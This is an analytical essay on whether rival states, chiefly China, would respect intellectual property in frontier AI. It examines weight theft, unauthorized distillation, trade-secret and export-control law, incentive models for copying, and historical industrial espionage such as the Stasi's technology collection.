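# Would a rival state respect intellectual property in AI? Copying, theft, export controls and the security of model weights

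## What a rival could take, and what protects it

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, is expensive to create, but copying parts of it costs almost nothing. A state that trails in AI can build its own models, buy access to foreign ones, train on their answers, or steal the files and methods behind them. Would intellectual-property rules stop such a state from taking a frontier model without permission? If not, which defences would still work?

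Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese companies and American models, and much of it comes from the American companies and agencies that make the accusations. Whether a rival would respect intellectual property also depends on what it takes. The law treats chips, trained models and training methods very differently. A chip is a physical object, a trained model is a file, and a training method may be an idea in an engineer's head.

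### What there is to take

Modern AI is largely a product of computing power, data and algorithms, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, a US research organisation. Developers combine these inputs in training to make a model, which then produces outputs for its users.

The computing power comes from specialised chips, which nobody can duplicate by copying a file. A thief with the complete design of an advanced chip would still need a factory able to make it. A state without such a factory has to get finished chips from someone else or rent time on theirs.

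Copying data costs almost nothing, but a rival may have little need to steal it. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and a rival can do much the same. Ownership of the data is also disputed. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI over the alleged copying of millions of its pictures. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American firms now complaining of copying face similar complaints. A rival that took only the data would still need chips, engineers and methods.

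Those methods are the know-how, the unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models, including code, training techniques and the design of chip clusters. Some of it runs to tens of thousands of lines of code, and some fits into a few sentences of conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to guard. They also report that better algorithms for language models halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Stolen know-how therefore lets a rival do more with a limited stock of chips.

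However, it does not produce a working model by itself. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model using people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the method before its publication would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. It would have needed chips, data and capable engineers to use the method.

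Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on suitable hardware. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers) takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes. A portable drive can hold that much, and a connection of one gigabit per second would carry one terabyte in a little over two hours. RAND sees some advantage for the defender in the file's size, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a leak of a small piece of information.

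Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Drawing on published estimates, RAND puts that cost at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The thief would still need the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, though RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights. The thief would also need inference compute, the computing power to run a trained model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, calls the marginal cost of serving a stolen model negligible. That is fair compared with the cost of training, but a state that wanted to use the model across its economy or army would need a great many chips, which the theft would not provide.

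The owner also cannot get a copied file back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Many of the safeguards that developers build in are part of the weights, and an adversary could remove them and redistribute the altered model, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. Damages paid to the developer would not undo the resulting harm, most of which would fall on other people.

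Outputs are the text, code and images that a model produces, and every customer receives them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a standard technique when the owner of the source model agrees, and Anthropic, one of the complaining companies, called it "a widely used and legitimate training method" in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly. Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the source company's terms, and it is then usually done through disguised accounts. Copying outputs costs little, but the copier needs its own model to train on them. Distillation cannot reproduce the full capabilities of a leading model or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to a Reuters investigation of November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate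 that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that this is far from the only factor in their progress.

### Which law covers which part

Trade-secret law comes closest to covering weights and know-how. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, sets the international standard. It protects information only while the information is not generally known or readily accessible in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. The rule applies to people who obtain the secret by breaching a contract or a confidence, or by inducing someone else to do so, and to third parties who knew of the breach or were grossly negligent in not knowing. It does not apply to a competitor who works out the same method independently. Because protection depends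 on reasonable steps, a developer who guards its weights carelessly weakens its own legal claim.

Trade-secret law protects a model's outputs poorly, because the developer discloses them on purpose. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considers the kind of distillation the companies describe "very unlikely" to support a trade-secret claim under current US law.

Copyright binds everyone in the territory where it applies, including people who never signed anything. Under Articles 9 and 10 of TRIPS, reproduced in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS AGREEMENT 3*, it covers expression and computer programs but not ideas, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such. It therefore protects a developer's source code. Whether it protects weights is much less certain, because they are numbers that an automated process computes. The Congressional Research Service reports that US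 courts have not recognised copyright in works that lack a human author, so a model's outputs may not qualify.

A patent gives its holder exclusive rights over an invention for at least twenty years from filing, in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Few developers would want to publish their best training methods, and a patent applies only in the country that granted it, so an American patent alone gives no rights inside China. Even if the rival state has granted a patent itself, Article 31 of TRIPS allows its government to use the invention, or authorise others to use it, without the owner's permission. The government must normally try to negotiate a licence first, except in a national emergency or for public non-commercial use. It must still pay the owner adequately.

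OpenAI's terms of service restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's do the same unless the company gives permission. These terms are contracts, so they bind whoever accepted them, which may be a shell account or a reseller rather than the laboratory that ends up with the data. Henderson and Lemley (2025), two American academics, doubt that courts would enforce many AI terms of use even against those who accepted them, and think anticompetitive provisions would fare worse than rules on responsible use. They object partly because such terms create something like copyright where the legislature created none. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that if every breach of a website's terms is "theft", the word has no limit.

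Export controls are a separate branch of law from intellectual property, and their purpose is national security. They require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. Intellectual property law lets the owner decide whether to sell, but an export control can forbid a sale that both buyer and seller want. The duty to comply falls first on the exporter, even when the target is a foreign company. The US Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that the department usually refuses. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues for such listings but acknowledges that American cloud providers and other suppliers then have to screen their customers. These controls depend on the seller complying and the buyer finding no other source, rather than on the buyer respecting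 anyone's property.

### The rules between governments

TRIPS mainly obliges governments to give private owners a remedy. Members must provide civil procedures, and their courts must have the power to order parties to produce evidence, grant injunctions and award damages. An American developer can therefore sue in a Chinese court over conduct in China. It can also sue at home, though a judgment there is of little use against a defendant with no assets within reach. A government that thinks another has broken the agreement can bring a dispute at the WTO. None of these remedies was designed for a case in which the government whose courts hear the claim also ordered the theft or profits from it.

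The agreement also has a security exception, Article 73, which lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and other supplies for a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". Because this list is finite, a state cannot treat every commercial dispute as a security matter. But the wording leaves much to the state's own judgement, and a government that regards AI as a military technology could at least argue that the exception applies.

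TRIPS contains no article on espionage. Governments have addressed it through a narrower political promise. In their communiqué of November 2015, the leaders of the G20 (2015), a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, affirmed that no country should conduct or support theft of intellectual property by digital means "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House (2015) presented the promise as building on a US–China agreement reached that September. The promise is aimed at commercial cyber espionage. Its wording does not cover spying for national security or theft by an insider who walks out with printed documents.

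The line between these two kinds of spying depends on intent, which is easier to judge for some technologies than for others. A state that steals the plans of a foreign missile plainly wants a weapon, and one that steals a recipe for house paint plainly wants to help a manufacturer. Intent is harder to judge when a state steals an AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A software company could use the model to repair its own product before release, and an army's cyber unit could use the same file to find a way into an adversary's systems. The state could truthfully say that it wanted the weights for defence, then let its companies use them the next day without having to steal anything more. An investigator who proved every detail of the break-in would still not know whether it broke the 2015 promise.

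An article in Just Security argues that capabilities Chinese companies distill from American models reach Chinese military and intelligence systems through Beijing's policy of joining civilian and military development. The article infers this from the policy and from the way models spread within China, and it documents no particular transfer. If the inference is right, a company that distills a model for commercial reasons can end up supplying the military.

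### States, companies and criminals

A theft "by China" could be the work of a Chinese intelligence service, a company based in China, or a person who hopes to sell to either. Discussions often fail to distinguish these. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, whose authors promote a secure communications product, presents mass thefts of American personal records, a Google engineer's conviction for taking AI trade secrets, and distillation by Chinese laboratories as parts of a strategy directed by the Communist Party's leaders. The engineer was founding AI companies in China while Google still employed him, which is as consistent with private ambition as with state direction. The article gives no evidence that the state directed the distillation.

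The official American accusations are more careful. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and write that the six acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government ordered the campaigns. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted in PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), likewise blamed "foreign entities" that are "principally based in China". A Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that government documents encourage distillation in industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

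China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", as ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai treats the charge as the start of a new round of technology controls. According to a US official cited by Reuters, Chinese regulators privately called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

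The difference matters because each kind of actor has different things to lose. A company wants foreign customers, suppliers and investors, and it can lose all of them through a lawsuit or a place on the Entity List. Neither measure has much effect on an intelligence service, which a foreign government has to deter, if it can, through diplomacy or retaliation. Criminals may have no foreign business to protect and no public name. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that worked on the RAND study, describes the attackers a developer has to plan for as ranging from opportunists after money to highly resourced state operations. A group without a data centre could make little use of a frontier model's weights itself, but it could sell them, possibly to a company or state that would never have risked the break-in.

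## When copying pays: the incentives of states and other actors

A government that thinks of copying a foreign AI model has to weigh what it expects to gain against what the attempt could cost. The rule below puts that comparison in one line. It is an original illustration with invented figures, and it does not come from the literature. Copying pays when

q·B > K + p·L + F

Here q is the chance of success, B is the benefit (the development time and money saved, plus any military value), and K is the cost of the attempt. The chance of attribution, p, is how likely the victim is to establish who did it with enough confidence to act, and L is the penalty that follows. F is the loss from the victim's side copying the copier's own secrets in retaliation.

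Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing a model worth $10 billion to it, giving an expected benefit of $3 billion. If the attempt costs $0.2 billion, the chance of attribution is 50 per cent and nobody retaliates in kind, the theft is worthwhile as long as 3 is greater than 0.2 + 0.5L, where L is the penalty in billions of dollars if the theft is attributed. The penalty must therefore exceed $5.6 billion to deter it. If better security cuts the chance of success to 3 per cent, the expected benefit falls to $0.3 billion and any penalty above $0.2 billion is enough. If the chance of success stays at 30 per cent but the chance of attribution is only 10 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $28 billion.

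Each of the main defences changes a different part of the sum, and some of them change it in both directions.

| Defence | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|
| Securing weights and know-how | Lowers q and raises K |
| Detecting and limiting extraction by users | Lowers q, raises K, and may raise p |
| Export controls on chips | Lower B for stolen weights, which need chips to run, but may raise B for know-how that saves chips |
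| Export controls on models and on access to them | Raise K for distillation, but also raise B by removing the lawful alternative |
| Lawsuits and sanctions | Raise L, if the threat is credible |

A thief gains only the difference in value between the stolen model and the best one it could get lawfully. A state that can rent a foreign model cheaply, or download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, therefore has less reason to steal. But if a state expects AI to decide a war and values the model at $100 billion, even a 3 per cent chance of success is worth $3 billion, and the penalty needed to deter it is back at $5.6 billion.

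L is also the penalty the copier expects, which can be much smaller than the threatened penalty. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that the US government had been about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If a copier thinks a government has only a one in four chance of carrying out its threat after attribution, the threatened penalty in the first example has to be four times as large, or $22.4 billion.

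Distillation differs from a break-in because the copier chooses how much to take. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) examines this choice in an economic model of two companies. An incumbent sells access to a leading AI model. A competitor buys that model's outputs at the market price, trains on them and sells a cheaper model of its own. Training on more outputs improves the copy, with diminishing returns, but never makes it as good as the original. When customers' taste for quality is evenly spread, the competitor distils most if the incumbent charges a moderate price. At a low price, the copy has little room to undercut the original, while at a high price even a poor copy can win customers by being cheaper.

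Sen and colleagues then assume that the chance of detection rises with the amount taken. Under this assumption, some finite penalty always deters the competitor completely, whatever the incumbent charges. Customers lose because the incumbent can then set monopoly prices. If nobody can detect distillation reliably, the incumbent can take away the competitor's market by distilling its own model and selling the cheaper version. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much it costs the incumbent to release the new model.

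These results apply much better to companies than to states, because they assume that somebody can collect the penalty and that the copier wants only sales. A cheap American model would undercut a Chinese company that had distilled an expensive one, but it would do little to discourage an army that wanted the capability for itself.

### Respect as a repeated game

The analysis so far has treated the theft as a single event. Two rivals that develop AI for decades repeatedly choose whether to steal, and each can base its conduct on what the other did before. Game theorists call this a repeated game.

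Let T be what a state gets in a round when it copies a partner who respects its secrets, R what it gets when both sides respect each other's secrets, and P what it gets when both copy. Suppose a victim retaliates permanently, so that one act of copying ends respect for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one.

A state that always respects the rules earns R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that copies earns T once and P ever after, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Respect is at least as good when

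δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 10, R = 4 and P = 3, the right-hand side is 6/7, so δ must be at least about 0.86, and a fairly patient state would hold back. With P = 5, the state is better off when everyone copies than when nobody does. The right-hand side becomes 6/5, and since δ cannot be greater than 1, no amount of patience is enough to make the state hold back.

A follower with few secrets of its own resembles this second case. If both sides copy, the follower gets the leader's best work and gives up little in return, so P is higher than R. For the leader, R is higher than P. An American official may sincerely see mutual respect as good for everybody, while a Chinese official sees a bargain in which only China gives anything up. The leader's threat to copy back is weak because the follower has few secrets to take, which is why F was zero in the earlier example.

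China's position may be changing. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Cipher Brief. If he was right, Z.ai has know-how that foreigners would want, and China has more to lose from a world without intellectual property rules. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so foreign rivals can already download it. A threat to steal its weights would be pointless, and only the unpublished methods used to make them would be worth taking.

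Military rivalry makes the disagreement worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a positive number for the strength of the rivalry. The paper uses this formula to argue that neither side in an arms race will slow down for safety, but the formula also applies to copying. Suppose ψ is 1, the leader has a capability of 10 and the follower has 4. If both respect each other's intellectual property, the follower's security is −6. If both copy and end up at 10, the follower's security is 0. The follower gains six points and the leader loses six, although the leader's own model is as good as before.

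Slow detection makes respect harder to sustain, even between equals. If copying stays hidden for m rounds, the copier collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵐ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the first example, going from one hidden round to three raises the required δ from 0.86 to 0.95. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI companies that agree to pace their research. If rivals must wait longer to observe a company's internal progress, the company can build a larger lead, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive.

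*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats agreements between states in the same way. If the other side detects a violation quickly, the first state to defect might have close to a 0.5 chance of winning the resulting race. If detection is slow, the chance might be much higher. Suppose winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and there is no risk of catastrophe. A defector with a 0.5 chance of winning then gains nothing on average, while one with a 0.8 chance can expect 1.6 times what the agreement gave it.

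A leader can make respect more likely by retaliating outside AI. If lost trade reduces the follower's payoff from mutual copying from 5 to 2, the required δ is 6/8, or 0.75, and respect becomes possible again. This works only if the follower can keep the trade by not copying. A government that restricts trade whatever the follower does can no longer use the loss of that trade as a threat.

Making theft impossible could provoke a rival to use force. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) discusses an American project to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It argues that rivals may keep pace with the project through espionage if they can, but may resort to military intervention if they cannot. The argument depends on the rival seeing the project as a threat to its survival, and few commercial models would be such a threat. Where it applies, perfect security would stop the copying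 without making the rival any more willing to accept falling behind.

### When countries choose to protect foreign inventions

Economists have long studied the closely related question of when a country that imports most of its technology should protect the rights of the foreigners who invented it. They usually call the inventing countries the North and the imitating countries the South. Chin and Grossman found in *Intellectual Property Rights and North-South Trade* that the interests of the two generally conflict in the simplest case, where only the North can innovate and the South copies at no cost.

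Helpman (1993), in *Innovation, Imitation, and Intellectual Property Rights*, worked out who gains and loses across a whole economy when the South tightens protection, which he represented as slower imitation. Saggi (2016), in *Trade, Intellectual Property Rights, and the World Trade Organization*, a survey of this research, explains that northern companies then keep making products that southern companies would otherwise have taken over, so northern goods become more expensive relative to southern ones. Consumers everywhere also pay more on average, because a larger share of goods comes from the North, where they cost more. Both effects hurt the South. The North gains from the first and loses from the second, and it loses overall if imitation was slow to begin with. When Helpman also let the pace of invention respond to the policy, tighter protection raised it for a time but lowered it in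 the long run. He concluded that "if anyone benefits, it is not the South".

*In Support of the TRIPs Agreement* (Jakobsson and Segerstrom, 2012) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which multinational companies can move production to the South. In the model, when the South tightens its protection, northern companies invent more and move more of their technology south, and southern consumers end up better off in the long run. This is plausible, since a company is more willing to bring its technology to a country where it expects to keep control of it. Saggi notes that developing countries' share of global foreign direct investment inflows rose from around 17 per cent in 1990 to just over 59 per cent in 2013, a period in which many of them strengthened their intellectual property laws, though much else changed in those years too. The argument is weaker still for frontier AI,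 because American export controls can forbid the transfer however well the receiving country protects secrets.

Chen and Puttitanun (2002), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation in Developing Countries*, model a country that copies foreigners and also has inventors of its own, which neither of the previous models allows for. In one sector, a domestic company imitates a better foreign product. In another, one domestic company develops new technology and a second imitates it. The government chooses a single level of protection for both sectors. Stronger protection makes the foreign product more expensive but encourages the domestic inventor. When a poor country starts to develop, it first becomes better at imitating, so it gains from weaker protection. Later its own inventors matter more, and it gains from stronger protection. The preferred level of protection can therefore follow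 a U shape as income rises.

They tested this on 64 developing countries, with data for every fifth year from 1975 to 1995. They measured protection with a 0-to-5 index of patent law and innovation by the number of residents' patent applications. Protection fell as income rose to about $2,010 per person, in 1995 dollars, and increased with income after that. Stronger protection was also associated with more domestic patent applications. The published version, Chen and Puttitanun (2005), extended the data to 2000 and found both patterns again.

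Besides income, pressure from trading partners affects how strongly a country protects intellectual property. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and Trade* (Auriol, Biancini and Paillacar, 2022) compared the size of the home market with the size of potential export markets for 112 countries. Protection first fell and then rose as the home market grew. It rose and then fell as the partners' markets grew, and partners with strong intellectual property protection accounted for all of that effect. A small country that needs foreign customers accepts its partners' rules. A large emerging economy can serve its own consumers with imitations and can better withstand sanctions. Rich countries with large markets and many inventors enforce the rules strictly out of self-interest.

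Auriol and colleagues disagree with Chen and Puttitanun about the domestic benefits of stricter protection. They found that it reduced patenting by companies in developing countries, with some evidence that it increased patenting by foreigners. It also reduced the number of products that a country began to export after others had invented them, which suggests that local companies had been learning by imitation. A government could therefore cite research in support of either stricter or weaker protection.

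*Trade, Innovation and Optimal Patent Protection* (Hémous, Lepot and colleagues, 2026) uses a model fitted to 2015 trade and patent data, with the world divided into twelve economies, to examine what governments would do without an agreement. A country that grants a patent pays higher prices at home, while the whole world benefits from the extra innovation, so every country in the model, including the United States, can gain by weakening its own protection. If they all act on that incentive, no country protects patents at all, and world welfare is 1.9 per cent below its actual level.

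The best cooperative arrangement in the same model raises world welfare by 7.4 per cent. Under it, the United States, Europe, Japan and a few others protect patents fully, while China, which the paper classes as large but not yet very innovative, gives no protection and gains around 8 per cent. The paper also finds that the TRIPS agreement by itself made developing countries worse off, but that the tariff cuts that came with WTO membership more than made up for it. On this account, poorer countries accepted the rules because they came in a package with access to foreign markets.

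Most of this research measures patent law, which limits how well it applies to AI, because frontier developers rely mainly on secrecy. A country can score well on a patent index even if its intelligence service steals secrets.

### Reasons for China to hold back

China has reasons of its own to protect intellectual property, even when it could ignore the rules. Its income is far above the level at which Chen and Puttitanun found that protection begins to rise, and its score on the index of patent law rose from 1.33 in 1985 to 4.08 in 2005. Its inventors need patents, and its AI companies need courts to stop departing engineers from taking their methods to competitors, which makes those companies a domestic lobby for stronger law.

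But stronger law at home need not bring restraint abroad. The U-shaped curve depends on Chen and Puttitanun's stated assumption that a government cannot protect one sector and neglect another, because its policy shapes what people regard as acceptable behaviour. That is reasonable for counterfeit goods on open sale but much less convincing for covert theft. The Chinese government can punish an engineer who steals from a Chinese company and reward one who steals from a foreign company, and few people need ever know about the second case.

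Chinese companies also want foreign customers and investors. Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and has business operations in the United States. Uren reports that Anthropic pointed this out in a letter urging American lawmakers to penalise Chinese laboratories for distillation. In the same letter, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it knew of. If the accusation is true, the listing was not enough to deter them, perhaps because they thought detection unlikely or doubted that the American government would act. A company can also buy records of a model's answers from a reseller, which makes it harder to show what the company itself knew.

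The size of China's home market weakens this restraint further, if the pattern in Auriol and colleagues' data holds for AI. A company that can make good profits in China alone loses less when other countries shut it out.

Copying can also keep the copier dependent. In Sen and colleagues' model the copy never overtakes the original, and a laboratory that relies on another's outputs has to copy again whenever the leader releases something better. This should worry a government that wants technological independence, though less so if its laboratories use distillation as a shortcut in some areas and do original work in others. Stolen know-how carries less risk of dependence, since engineers can learn from a training method and improve on it. The risk of dependence is therefore a good reason not to rely on copying, but only a weak reason to avoid it entirely.

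Several actors in China can decide whether to copy. The state includes a commerce ministry that negotiates with Washington and intelligence services that collect foreign secrets, and neither runs the country's private AI companies day to day. Leaders in Beijing might conclude that respecting intellectual property is in the national interest and still fail to make everyone comply. They might also choose not to try very hard. Either way, a single agency or company that decides to copy is enough to cause an American developer's loss.

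China would have reason to respect intellectual property in AI under several conditions, not all of which hold today. It would need secrets that others could take, so that mutual copying left it worse off. The other side would need to detect violations quickly and make a credible threat to respond. China would also need to gain something by not copying, which it won't expect to do if it thinks controls on chips and models will stay in place regardless. Lawful access to good models would help, though the United States may not want to offer access to the most capable ones.

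These conditions are easier to meet for commercial products than for systems with great military value. A Chinese company with foreign customers may well decide that openly breaking American law would do it more harm than good, but an intelligence service that thinks a set of weights could change the balance of power has little reason to reach the same conclusion. A developer protecting such weights should assume that somebody will try to take them.

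### Criminals, leakers and terrorist groups

Trade retaliation does little to deter people who do no legitimate trade. A criminal gang wants money, so its B is the price a buyer will pay or the ransom a developer will pay to prevent publication. Its L is mostly the risk of prison, which depends on whether the country where its members live will arrest them. The cost of the attempt, K, matters more to a gang than to a state. If better security raised K from $1 million to $50 million (again, invented figures), most gangs would have to give up, but a large intelligence service could still pay.

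The boundary between gangs and governments is not always clear. Uren discusses the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The New York Times blamed Russian hackers and raised the possibility, which Uren doubts, that their government had directed them. He points out that criminals may work alone, enjoy protection as long as they harm Russia's adversaries, or carry out a specific task for the state. The victim often cannot tell which. Even if it could, Britain has little left to threaten Russia with, because Russia is already under such heavy sanctions. A gang that stole model weights under similar protection would face both a low p and a low L.

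Small traders seeking a modest profit can do damage without any geopolitical motive. The resellers who give Chinese users access to American models serve students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies, and according to Uren some of them also sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers. Closing one reseller down doesn't remove the demand, so another can take over its customers.

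A leaker may not want money. An employee who believes that a powerful model should belong to everyone, or who bears a grudge against the company, could publish the weights. Someone with legitimate access is likely to succeed with little effort or expense. Penalties can work better here than against a state, because the leaker usually lives within reach of courts in the company's country and has a career and a home to lose, but they do not deter someone who has decided to accept prison. The leak would also change the incentives of every other actor, since a rival state could download the weights without breaking into anything, and there would be no theft to attribute to it.

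Terrorist groups have the least to fear from additional penalties, because governments are already trying to capture or kill their members. They value a model for the harm it could help them do, and neither lawsuits nor export sanctions reduce that value. Most would probably find it very hard to steal weights from a well-guarded developer. They could more easily use a model that somebody else had stolen and published, renting computers if it was too large for their own. The best chance of keeping such a model from them is to prevent the original theft.

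## How states have treated foreign technology

States took each other's technology long before AI. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) recounts how two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China in the sixth century and gave the Byzantine Empire a silk industry. If incentives drive this behaviour, a state should copy while it is behind and copy less once it has secrets of its own to lose or expects a serious penalty. The early United States, the Soviet Union, East Germany and China had very different political systems, so ideology is unlikely to explain a pattern that holds for all of them.

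### The United States as a copier

In the late eighteenth century Britain had the best machines for spinning cotton. To keep the machines and the know-how from leaving the country, its government banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of the artisans who built and ran it. An Irish act of 1785 set a £500 fine and a year in prison for enticing textile workers abroad, and a £200 fine for exporting certain tools.

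American officials encouraged people to break Britain's restrictions on taking industrial technology abroad. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, proposed in 1791 to reward anyone who brought in "improvements and secrets of extraordinary value", as Klein writes on History.com. Some state legislatures offered rewards for the machine designs of the English inventor Richard Arkwright, according to American Heritage's *1790 Two Hundred Years Ago* (2025). Samuel Slater, who had mastered those machines during nearly seven years as an apprentice in a Derbyshire mill, sailed in 1789 and had reproduced them in Rhode Island a year later. Thousands of other mechanics disguised themselves as labourers to leave Britain, and at least 300 were working around Philadelphia by 1812, according to a history textbook from Macmillan.

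Customs officers could search trunks for drawings, but they could do little to stop mechanics from carrying designs abroad in memory. Even so, one mill did not make American industry equal to Britain's. British manufacturers kept improving their machines, and two decades later the Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell studied their power looms on a visit to Britain before his company built its own. The historian Doron Ben-Atar, whom Glitz and Meyersson quote, writes that the United States became the world's industrial leader by illicitly appropriating European inventions. Copying clearly helped American industry get started, but it does not fully explain the country's rise, because the United States also had abundant land, a growing market and many inventors of its own.

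Britain ended its controls on technology before Americans stopped copying it. Parliament lifted the ban on emigrating artisans in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. American law was slow to protect foreigners. Only citizens could obtain patents under the Patent Act of 1793. Foreigners could apply under an act of 1836, but British subjects paid $500 for an application that cost Americans $30. Foreign authors could not get American copyright until 1891. By then many American authors and inventors wanted protection abroad, which is consistent with the finding that countries strengthen their intellectual property rules as their own inventors become more important.

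The United States had strong patent laws but still took foreign know-how when it seemed valuable enough. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the American chemical industry caught up in the nineteenth century partly by hiring German chemists who brought trade secrets with them. After the Second World War, as the Cold War began, the US government recruited hundreds of German scientists.

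### The Soviet Union

The KGB, the Soviet security service, set up Directorate T in 1970 to collect Western research, with an operating arm known as Line X, according to Oleson (2024). Some American officials suspected a large programme but could not document it. Then a KGB colonel, Vladimir Vetrov, whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, photographed 4,000 documents about the programme. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) recounts that President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov in the summer of 1981.

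The 1970s were also the years of détente, when East and West traded more and quarrelled less. Weiss, who had worked on the US National Security Council, writes that Soviet leaders saw better relations as a way to get grain, credit and technology. More trade did not curb Soviet theft of technology, and could hardly have done so, because Western governments did not know the scale of the theft and so could not make trade depend on stopping it.

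Western governments used the Farewell papers to identify Line X officers, and France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. American officials also arranged for Soviet collectors to obtain doctored components and flawed plans, the deception that gave Weiss's article its title. Such deception makes theft less valuable, because a state that discovers one bad design has to check all the others. How much damage the operation did is uncertain, because much of the story comes from people who took part.

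Copying computers had a different drawback. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base a common family of computers on IBM's System/360, released in 1964. Compatibility was a real saving because the machines could run the large stock of software written for IBM's. But the first Soviet-bloc models appeared only in the early 1970s, after IBM had brought out the System/360's successor, the System/370. The copiers had tied themselves to IBM's designs and had to follow each new generation. Critics within Soviet computing also complained that the decision pushed aside promising Soviet designs.

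### East Germany, where the thief's records survive

Most estimates of what espionage is worth come from victims, who can only guess what the thief did with the material. East Germany is an exception because some of the thief's own records survive. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants delivered from the West, which survived the state's collapse by luck. It lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords.

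Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors. They then measured each sector's total factor productivity, its output from a given amount of labour and capital, in East and West Germany from 1970 to 1989. If espionage worked, West Germany's lead should have shrunk faster, or grown more slowly, in sectors that had recently received more stolen information. They controlled for each side's own research, measured by patent applications, and for how far behind the eastern sector was to begin with.

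A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to grow anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis in two ways. The first used only information from informants already in place at the start of the period, whom the Stasi could not have recruited in response to later events. The second used the sudden disappearance of some informants, which cut off the flow of information for reasons unrelated to the industry's prospects. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. As a further check, they looked at West Germany's productivity relative to other developed economies, which had not received the Stasi's information, and found no effect.

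*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimated that without East Germany's spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a productivity gain of about 15 per cent from the spying, and puts the return at roughly €10 billion a year. The 2017 working paper had found a smaller benefit. It estimated that West German industry was on average 189 per cent more productive than East German industry in 1989, and that the gap would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. On either estimate, East Germany remained far behind after two decades of very productive spying.

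The benefit varied widely around the average. About two thirds of the items that could be matched to a sector concerned computers, electronics and office equipment. The working paper put the West's lead in that sector at 416 per cent in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 562 per cent without espionage. A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, which was greatest in sectors already close to the West German level. Engineers can presumably do more with a stolen document when they already nearly understand the technology.

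The Stasi also took requests from industry. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked it for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and in 1988 several informants delivered chips and manufacturing information. The Stasi had a branch office on the company's premises. American officials later accused China of maintaining the same kind of direct link between an intelligence service and a manufacturer.

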